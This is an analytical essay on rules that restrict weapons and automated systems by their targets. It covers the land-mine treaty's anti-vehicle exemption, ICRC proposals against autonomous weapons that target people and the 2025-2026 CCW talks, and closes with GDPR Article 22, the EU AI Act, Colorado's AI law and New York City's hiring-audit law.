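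The departing countries' plans are large compared with what the ban has achieved. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that, according to the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid, Poland intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers and Finland plans to make a million from 2028. Poland alone would own roughly a quarter as many mines as 94 countries have destroyed. The organisation's head, Raymond Johansen, thinks this is a mistake because anti-personnel mines have very little use in modern war and almost all their victims are civilians, though the five departing governments evidently disagree about how useful the mines are.

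The treaty's influence on outsiders may also be weakening. The United States never joined, but for years it mostly followed the treaty's terms. It made no new anti-personnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would lift the geographic limits on using mines and let commanders decide when to deploy self-deactivating ones.

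Nobody in this episode seems to have disputed the distinction between mines aimed at people and mines aimed at vehicles. A government that wanted to cheat could have relabelled its mines, as the American delegation tried to do in 1997. These five governments left the treaty openly, which suggests that the definition was clear enough to constrain them and that they no longer wanted to be constrained.

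### Did the exemption make the ban possible?

Armies may have accepted the ban because it left their anti-vehicle mines alone. The evidence for this is indirect but reasonably good. Judging by the argument at Oslo over anti-handling devices, several governments cared about keeping these mines effective. Even the 31 sponsors of the later protocol, who wanted stricter rules, meant to keep the weapon. If the 1997 treaty had banned both kinds of mine, some of these governments would probably have stayed out.

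The protocol's collapse is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Of the five governments that blocked it, only Belarus belongs to the Ottawa Convention. The other four stayed out of the mine ban even with the exemption, so their opposition is little evidence of what the convention's members would have accepted. The convention succeeded partly because its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW, which kept Russia and China from blocking it.

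The other reading is that the exemption left a lasting gap. Anti-vehicle mines caused only 157 recorded casualties in 2024, which partly supports Russia's old doubts. That number is surely too low, because some of the mines recorded without a type must have been anti-vehicle mines. If all of them were, the anti-vehicle share of casualties would rise from 3% to about 15%, before counting any improvised mines. Casualty figures also exclude indirect harm. A mine on the only road into a district can block food and medicine and keep refugees from going home, even if nobody drives over it.

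Exempting anti-vehicle mines seems to have been the right choice. These mines still hurt people, but probably far fewer than anti-personnel and improvised mines do, and a broader treaty with fewer members might have led to the destruction of far fewer than 55 million mines. For AI, this modestly supports a narrow rule that governments will adopt. But leaving the rest for later is risky, because the governments that wanted to restrict anti-vehicle mines no longer had the pressure of a single negotiation by the time they tried.

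The withdrawals complicate this judgement. The exemption let Poland and Finland keep as many anti-vehicle mines as they liked, but they still left the treaty once they felt threatened. The exemption may have helped persuade armies to accept the treaty without giving them much reason to stay in it.

Only a conference outside the CCW could have shown whether the members would have gone further on anti-vehicle mines. Norway announced such a conference on cluster munitions in November 2006, after the CCW also refused to negotiate a ban on those, and a treaty followed in 2008. The American delegation said at the time that governments frustrated over anti-vehicle mines would wait for the CCW rather than do the same.

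## Should autonomous weapons be forbidden to target people?

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target and an area to search, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when it strikes, whereas a gunner who fires at map coordinates chooses the place and time directly. In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes describes using such a weapon as applying force to a "what" instead of a "where and when". Land mines and some torpedoes and missile-defence systems work this way, so the mechanism is much older than modern AI.

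All these weapons need a *target profile*, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. A sensor collects data, a mechanism compares the data with the profile, and the weapon fires if they match. In a simple anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate, the mechanism is a spring, and the profile is any weight above about 10 kg. Some anti-armour weapons use the shape of a vehicle's heat signature as the profile, and some torpedoes use the sound of a ship. A weapon for attacking people could use a camera and software that responds to human contours or gestures.

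The profile only approximates what the user wants to hit. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on engine heat, which a commander uses to destroy armoured vehicles, but a farmer's truck also fits the profile. A narrower profile would exclude more trucks but miss any tank with an unusual heat pattern. Moyes therefore thinks commanders must know everything that fits the profile, including things nobody means to attack. This is harder when the profile comes from machine learning, because the features that trigger a match may not resemble anything a person would notice.

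### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes a ban and a companion restriction. The ban would forbid developing and using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile "otherwise represents" people.

Much of this wording comes from the mine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, but the ICRC made some useful changes. It replaced "designed" with "designed or used", so an army could not excuse itself by citing the manufacturer's intentions. The clause on target profiles covers weapons that search for their victims, such as a drone that stores one man's face and can find him without waiting for him to approach. The proposal is narrower than the mine treaty in one respect, since the treaty also forbids stockpiling and transfer.

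One of the treaty's old problems remains. Suppose a commander launches a heat-seeking drone built to attack trucks, knowing that it would also respond to a few soldiers sitting around a fire. It is not obvious whether the commander has "used" the drone in a manner that people trigger. Governments that disagreed about tilt rods on anti-vehicle mines would probably disagree about this drone too.

The ban covers autonomous weapons whose target profiles represent people, so an autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank and kill the crew inside.

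The companion rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only *military objectives by nature*, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. International humanitarian law allows armies to attack a wider range of objects, because a civilian object can become a lawful target through its location (a bridge on a supply route), its use (a school where troops are living) or its purpose (a hotel an army is about to take over).

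The ICRC explains the restriction with the example of a civilian bus. The enemy may lawfully attack the bus while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it goes back to carrying only civilians. The bus looks the same either way, so an autonomous weapon launched in the morning against that kind of bus could hit it in the afternoon, when it is full of commuters. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between the launch and the strike.

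The restriction would limit some armies more than others. Many armed groups fight from ordinary pickup trucks with a machine gun on the back, and it is debatable whether such a truck is military by nature. Autonomous weapons might therefore lose most of their usefulness against these groups, though they would lose little against tanks.

### Arguments for the ban and the replies to them

Most people probably worry first that an autonomous weapon will kill the wrong person. Maya Brehm, in the 2019 Article 36 note on targeting people, argues that the law's categories do not translate well into sensor data. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether somebody is doing so depends on context. Detecting a rifle is not enough, since a farmer might carry one to guard livestock. If there is doubt, the law requires an attacker to presume that the person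 is protected.

A small error rate can also do a lot of harm where civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose a town has 2,000 adults, of whom 40 are enemy fighters. A weapon whose profile matches 95% of the fighters and only 2% of the civilians would match 38 fighters and about 39 civilians, so about half its victims would be people whom the law protects. On an almost empty stretch of front with the same 40 fighters and only five civilians, it would very likely match no civilians. These numbers are invented, but they show why a weapon's accuracy in tests is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use in a particular place.

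The best reply is that soldiers make terrible mistakes too. They get tired, frightened and angry, and they often have to shoot first or risk dying. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire until the evidence is much stronger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block a weapon from firing when a strike would break the law. Russia makes a similar claim about autonomous weapons in general. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that they had "big advantages" for complying with humanitarian law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

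Brehm dismisses Arkin's proposal as an imaginary fix that relies on technology nobody has specified. That seems a little too quick, since image recognition has improved greatly since 2019 and might well be better than a frightened soldier at telling a rifle from a shovel. But an army could get most of this benefit without autonomous weapons. A drone pilot far from the front is not in danger either, and the ICRC's ban would allow software that warns the pilot about a probable civilian or blocks the shot, as long as a person selects the target. The ban would prevent an army from attacking people when there is no time for a human decision or when jamming has cut the link to the pilot. This is a real military disadvantage, though a smaller one than comparing soldiers with machines would suggest.

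Another reply is to keep civilians away from the weapon. Moyes thinks a weapon that targets people as such might be lawful only where its users have effectively excluded civilians, for example from a fenced border strip. Brehm calls this a work-around and worries that once an army has declared a danger zone, it may start to expect people inside to prove that they are not targets, even though the law puts the burden on the attacker.

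A fence also does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Humanitarian law forbids attacking them, and it forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating these rules. These soldiers can be hard to recognize, because a wounded soldier may still have a uniform and rifle, and people surrender in many different ways.

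Defenders of autonomous weapons can rightly point out that an artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either, but a gunner decides to fire shortly before the shell lands. An autonomous weapon might search an area for hours, and a soldier who was a lawful target at launch could be lying unconscious by the time it arrives. The objection that these weapons cannot accept a surrender is therefore strong against those that search for a long time and weak against those that strike within seconds. A strict time limit would partly address it.

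Designers could also add a second profile for things the weapon must not attack, such as a raised white flag or a red cross. Moyes objects that this again reverses the burden, because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Moyes also argues that it could put protective emblems at risk once fighters learned that displaying one stops an attack.

Moyes and Brehm both object on grounds of dignity to a process in which people become data points and a machine kills them for matching a pattern, without anyone considering them as people. This objection does not depend on error rates. Moyes applies it to soldiers as much as to civilians, and distinguishes it from an objection to killing people as such, since a weapon that destroys a tank may kill the crew without representing them as targets.

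It is hard to know how much this objection should count. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either, and a mine responds only to its victim's weight. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, someone who rejected them on grounds of dignity would have to explain to the additional victims' families why the process mattered more. Brehm would answer that a commander must keep the discretion not to attack, even when a person fits the description of a lawful target. That is a reason to care about the process, and it holds however good sensors become, but it is probably not enough on its own to outweigh a large difference in deaths.

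Because of bias, some of these errors fall more heavily on particular groups. Moyes points to the American practice of counting "military-age" men killed in drone strikes as combatants. If officials use age and sex to classify the dead, someone might also use them to choose targets. Moyes also notes that humanitarian law does not explicitly forbid using age, race or gender to identify combatants in a war between states. Defenders of these weapons can reply that soldiers are biased too, and that engineers can test software on thousands of images and correct it, which they can't do with soldiers. This is a good reply if outsiders can see the tests, but Brehm doubts that they will, given military and corporate secrecy. On balance, bias looks like a better argument for compulsory testing than for a complete ban.

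The ICRC also fears that weapons for targeting people will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that attacks whoever matches a profile would likely be incompatible with that. A ban on development would help because manufacturers would have no such weapons to sell to police. A ban that covered only war might not help, since governments have banned tear gas as a method of warfare but still allow their police to use it. Armed groups would be harder to stop, since many build their own mines despite the mine treaty, and hobby drones with cameras aren't difficult to obtain.

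Many governments that oppose a new treaty say that existing law is enough. It already prohibits attacks on civilians and surrendered soldiers, as well as weapons that cannot distinguish lawful targets from protected ones. On this view, a ban would be redundant for autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law and hard to justify for those that can. The argument does apply to the worst weapons.

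Without a ban on targeting people, each government judges its own weapons. Many states hold legal reviews before they adopt a weapon, but Moyes points out that these are national procedures that check only for violations of existing law. Existing law has no explicit rule on, for example, a weapon that develops its own target profiles during an operation. Governments also had rules against the indiscriminate use of mines before 1997, but soldiers kept laying them in ways that killed civilians. Governments banned anti-personnel mines because case-by-case judgement had not prevented these deaths.

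### Precedents and the land-mine model

Brehm's precedents are older rules that treat people and objects differently:

- The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding bullets by forbidding explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Artillery shells were heavier, so they stayed lawful.
- A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers against optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind a person incidentally.
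- Customary law restricts the use of incendiary weapons against people, though it makes an exception where a less harmful weapon is not feasible.

These rules show that governments can draw a line between people and objects and keep it for a long time. They are weaker support for banning autonomous weapons that target people, because they all concern what a weapon does to a body. An autonomous weapon might fire the same bullet as a soldier and cause the same wound, but supporters of the ban object to how the weapon came to fire it. Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent, since they are defined partly by what triggers them, but the campaign against them still relied mostly on what they did to civilians.

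Rosert and Sauer object to modelling the campaign against autonomous weapons on earlier campaigns against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Their objection starts from a similar difference. A mine is a distinct object that campaigners can show to the public, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a gun, sometimes without changing how it looks. It is also risky to argue that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better technology might undermine that claim. Rosert and Sauer would put more emphasis on human control and human dignity.

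The criticism seems right for the campaign's early slogans, which treated "killer robots" as a class of object, but it applies less to a ban on targeting people. Such a ban requires governments to agree only on what a target profile may represent, not on what a robot is, and lawyers and engineers already have some experience of that question from mines. The ban still has the problem that a profile is software, so nobody can photograph it or find it by looking at the weapon.

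### Is the ban too narrow?

Some supporters of regulation, including Brehm, think a ban on targeting people would leave out too much, though Brehm supports such a ban. On this point she argues mainly against a German army paper of October 2019, which raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons "primarily intended" for use against people and suggested that prohibiting lethal ones would be enough. The paper left out weapons intended mainly for use against objects such as tanks or ships, weapons with several purposes, and weapons that apply force to people by "less-lethal" means.

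Some of these exceptions are large. A drone that can attack both vehicles and people would escape the ban because it has several purposes, and a manufacturer could easily give any drone a second purpose. The word "primarily" creates the same problem that led the drafters of the mine treaty to remove it. A weapon that blinds or injures people without killing them would also be exempt.

More broadly, Brehm argues that weapons for attacking objects raise many of the same concerns. A strike on a building may kill the people inside, and a commander can lose control of an anti-ship weapon as easily as an anti-personnel one. Brehm accepts that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances, which governments have yet to define. Banning only the targeting of people could make attacks on all other targets look acceptable.

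The history of anti-vehicle mines supports this worry to some extent, because governments postponed the question and never agreed on it later. Still, it is probably better to add rules for other targets than to give up the ban. The ICRC's proposals combine the ban with a limit to military objectives by nature and requirements for human judgement and testing. A government could accept the ban and reject the rest, but that is true of any proposal with more than one part.

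### The negotiations of 2025 and 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts open to all the convention's parties had to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

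The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) advised governments to confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". The ICRC later described this as the restriction to military objectives by nature, but the December wording was looser, since a bus might count as a military object while soldiers are using it. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out targeting soldiers, because a person is not an object. But the clause's stated aim was to protect civilians, and it was one of several measures that governments "should" take. A separate clause suggested limiting the types of target to keep a weapon's effects under control.

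Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) that some participants in an online consultation in January 2026 asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people. But the discussion was moving away from such a ban. In March, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

The limit to military objects was removed between December and early July. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists a further version of the rolling text from 5 June and a draft final report from 7 July. In August the ICRC complained that the limit's removal and the lack of any ban on targeting people "significantly undermine" the draft. It still called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, and asked governments to restore the limit and add the ban.

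The drafts and the ICRC's proposals would have treated these targets differently:

| Target of an autonomous weapon | ICRC proposals | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank with its crew inside | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Civilian bus carrying troops | Not allowed | Unclear | Allowed if existing law permits the attack |
| Enemy soldier | Banned | Advised against, if "objects" excludes people | Allowed if existing law permits the attack |

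Even the allowed attacks would have had to meet the general requirements of humanitarian law and human control.

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. A revised draft of 3 September dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. In the transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that governments already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

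More cuts followed before the group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on them. Several of the deletions affect the arguments for protecting people from autonomous targeting:

- References to design and development went, although the ICRC's ban would cover development.
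- The scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law, which excludes the human rights law that governs policing.
- The mention of ethical considerations, the obvious place for arguments about dignity, disappeared.
- So did the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which could have helped investigators find out why a weapon attacked the wrong person.

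The final report discusses targets mainly to define which weapons it covers. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted the definition that "specific group of targets" means targets the attack's planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon falls within the definition if the planners give it only a category, such as tanks, and it then determines which ones to strike.

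The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on the system's purpose or primary function. This wording avoids the dispute about design that troubled the mine treaty for years, but it also makes the definition closer to a capability-based rule than to a target-based one. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves, whether those targets are missiles or people.

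Neither Human Rights Watch's account of the final report nor the chair's presentation of it to the preparatory meeting mentions a ban on targeting people or a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Both ICRC proposals therefore appear to have failed, and existing humanitarian law still determines whether an autonomous weapon may attack a soldier.

### Who opposes a binding ban

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States has also argued that existing law is sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Türkiye was ready to accept the expert group's report but said the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It also insisted that the report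 should not restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code.

These objections apply to any binding rules on autonomous weapons, and military interest is clearly part of the reason for them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. Their legal argument could still be right, but this interest suggests that a better answer to it would not change their votes.

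The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. Any one of the 128 parties could block the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

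Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the United Kingdom also prefers to keep the talks in the CCW. By September, 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, backed negotiations on a binding instrument. They support rules on autonomous weapons in general, and it is unclear how many would agree to a ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, wants negotiators to address such a ban, and noted in August that the expert group had not been discussing one.

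## How do laws restrict AI that makes decisions about people?

Several governments already restrict civilian software that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a visa, although governments have not agreed to stop autonomous weapons from targeting people. The main laws on civilian software are in the European Union, Colorado and New York City. They apply because the software affects a person, mostly regardless of how capable it is. It is harder to define what counts as a "decision", because much of this software produces a score or a ranking and leaves a person to act on it.

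### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

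The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right works as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

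Under Article 22, involving a person before a decision may therefore take it outside the article's scope, while access to a person afterwards is one of the safeguards. A company that finds the safeguards expensive has a reason to involve somebody before the decision instead. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. The word resembles "primarily" in the older mine protocol, which the drafters of the Ottawa Convention removed because it could excuse so much.

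The 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method but refused, citing trade secrecy, to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

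If the court had accepted this, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because lenders generally don't have the information needed to do so. The court avoided this gap by treating the score as the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, so it no longer mattered whether a bank clerk had signed the refusal.

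This is close to the function test in the dispute over anti-vehicle mines, since the court looked at what the score did in practice instead of who formally made the decision. The reasoning answers SCHUFA's argument well, but it depends on facts that vary between lenders. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal analysis, points out that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use the scores. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, but it is less clear how a court would rule on a bank that refuses 60%.

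The ruling may also help people less when one company handles both the scoring and the lending. The court was worried about evasion in cases with three parties, where the agency and the lender could each say the other was responsible. A bank that calculates its own scores and has a clerk approve every refusal has the information that OQ wanted, so part of the court's argument doesn't apply. The court's broad reading of "decision" might still cover the bank's score, but a future case would have to settle that.

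The ruling applies even to simple technology. SCHUFA puts a person into a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave like the others, which a fairly simple statistical formula can do. The EU's AI Act is narrower in this respect, covering only systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, some automated decision-making software does not qualify. A lender that replaced a trained model with a fixed checklist might escape the AI Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

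### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act has four levels: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with only transparency duties, and everything else, which it leaves unregulated. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models and excludes military systems. Article 5 contains the bans. Those that have applied since February 2025 include:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
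- predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- real-time facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for certain serious cases

The emotion ban is a target-based rule because it depends on whose emotions the software reads and in what situation. Software that reads faces for signs of boredom is banned if used on employees or pupils but classed as high-risk if used on shoppers. The best reason for the difference is probably that employees and pupils can't easily walk away.

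The crime-prediction ban also contains the word "solely", but it is harder to evade. The act allows AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime only if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A police force cannot avoid the ban just by having an officer approve each prediction, because the officer needs evidence that does not come from the profile.

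Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026). They cover AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both apply because of the person depicted, though neither involves a decision about anyone, and they are drafted more carefully than most rules based on what AI acts upon.

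The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans providers from selling a system intended to make such images. It also bans them from selling one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes the images "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such images, so images made by accident don't count.

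This combines the two tests that divided the parties to the mine ban treaty. A provider cannot rely on its stated intentions if anybody can easily make the system produce the forbidden images, but it is not liable for everything an expert could force the system to do. The words about technical modification serve roughly the same purpose as "easily" in the Red Cross's reading of the mine treaty, except that they are in the law itself.

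### The list of sensitive areas

Most AI that makes decisions about people falls under Annex III instead, which makes it high-risk but lawful. The annex has eight areas, and only critical infrastructure is not mainly about people. The uses listed in the European Commission's draft guidelines include:

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Education | Admitting students, evaluating what they have learned, detecting prohibited behaviour |
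| Employment | Recruiting and selecting staff, managing relationships at work |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls |
| Policing | Assessing who may offend, reoffend or become a victim, judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration | Assessing the risk posed by travellers, helping officials examine visa and asylum applications |

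The remaining two areas are biometrics, and justice and elections. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk under this part of the act, however much it affects people. For example, the list does not cover screening tenants for a private landlord, although it would cover a tool that scored their credit. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new act of parliament, subject to conditions.

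Even who counts as a person can be unclear. Under the draft guidelines, sole traders are natural persons in relation to their business, but a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. The distinction is slight for a self-employed plumber, whose business debts are usually personal debts too and who could lose a home as well as a van because of a low score.

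The duties for high-risk systems can also require data that companies normally may not use. To check whether its system discriminates against an ethnic minority, a provider needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The European Union's 2026 amendments let providers and users process this data when strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

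### The exception in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk class even though their use is on the list. Enzai, an AI governance company, summarises the four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among job applications
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed, such as polishing the language of a finished report
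- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment, such as flagging a teacher whose marks have become unusually harsh
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating documents before an official reads them

All four conditions are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission's draft says that the conditions "must be interpreted narrowly", because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider has to show that its system meets at least one condition.

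The exception never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, ability to pay or performance at work. Nearly every tool that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers does this, so the exception is narrow and mostly useful for clerical software that supports a decision.

Human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, but the European Commission accepts human involvement as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or improves finished work. A module of a larger high-risk system can also be exempt, but only if it is separable and its output does not feed into the decision about the person.

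The provider still classifies its own system. It must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must submit. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance company, who expects most providers to make mistakes on Article 6(3). A-LIGN benefits from such worries, but the draft's chapter on Annex III is nearly 150 pages long, which suggests that classification is difficult.

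Nobody yet knows how well the exception works because the duties it removes have not taken effect. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them by 16 months, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

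| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the act, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

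The missing standards matter because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing reports that they published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company could therefore sell a hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 and the same tool to a thousand more in 2028, all without meeting the duties. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

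The concession may be smaller in practice, because companies update software often and a hiring model from 2027 will soon be out of date. Its size depends largely on which updates count as significant. A provider that retrains its model on new data every month might be changing the design each time, but it could argue that retraining never changes the design.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a law on AI and "consequential decisions" in May 2024. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes it as the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI systems. The law would have required organisations that used such systems to manage the systems' risks, but it never took effect.

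Colorado legislators first delayed the start of the state's 2024 AI law from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, Attorney General Phillip Weiser said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. An executive order from President Trump against state AI laws added to the uncertainty. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

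Colorado's new AI law covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, when those outputs "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists these decisions as those about jobs, housing, schooling, medical care, insurance, loans and other financial services, and access to essential government services. The law replaces the broad duties of the 2024 version with ones that focus on notice, record-keeping and human review.

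Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same day (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). So companies may have little time to read the rules before having to comply.

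Through two years of delay, litigation and repeal, Colorado kept the idea of protecting people from consequential decisions but dropped much of what it would have required of companies. This is some evidence that legislators can agree more easily on which decisions matter than on how much to require, although this is only one state and the federal pressure was unusual.

### What happened in New York City

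New York City has the most evidence on how these laws work, because it began enforcing its own in July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the audit and post a notice with the job listing.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.7. Under the common "four-fifths" rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

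For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had posted in the law's first year. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. Others may have decided that their tools fell outside the legal definition, which gives employers a lot of discretion. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a tool counts if its output is the only criterion or the most significant one, or if it overrides a human decision. The investigators could not see how employers weighed the output, so the study's title refers to a "null" result, which is neither compliance nor a violation.

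An employer could stay outside New York's definition because it depends on the weight given to the tool's score, which the employer chooses. Suppose a company's hiring policy gives the score a weight of 30%, and gives experience and the recruiter's impression 35% each. The score officially counts least. But if recruiters see it before they form an impression, a bad score may also lower their impression, and the tool may determine most of the results. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court considered how often lenders followed the credit score, a test that would probably cover this hiring tool.

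Employers also have a reason to prefer this reading, because publishing an impact ratio of 0.7 could bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Quietly deciding that the law does not apply has no consequences unless somebody checks.

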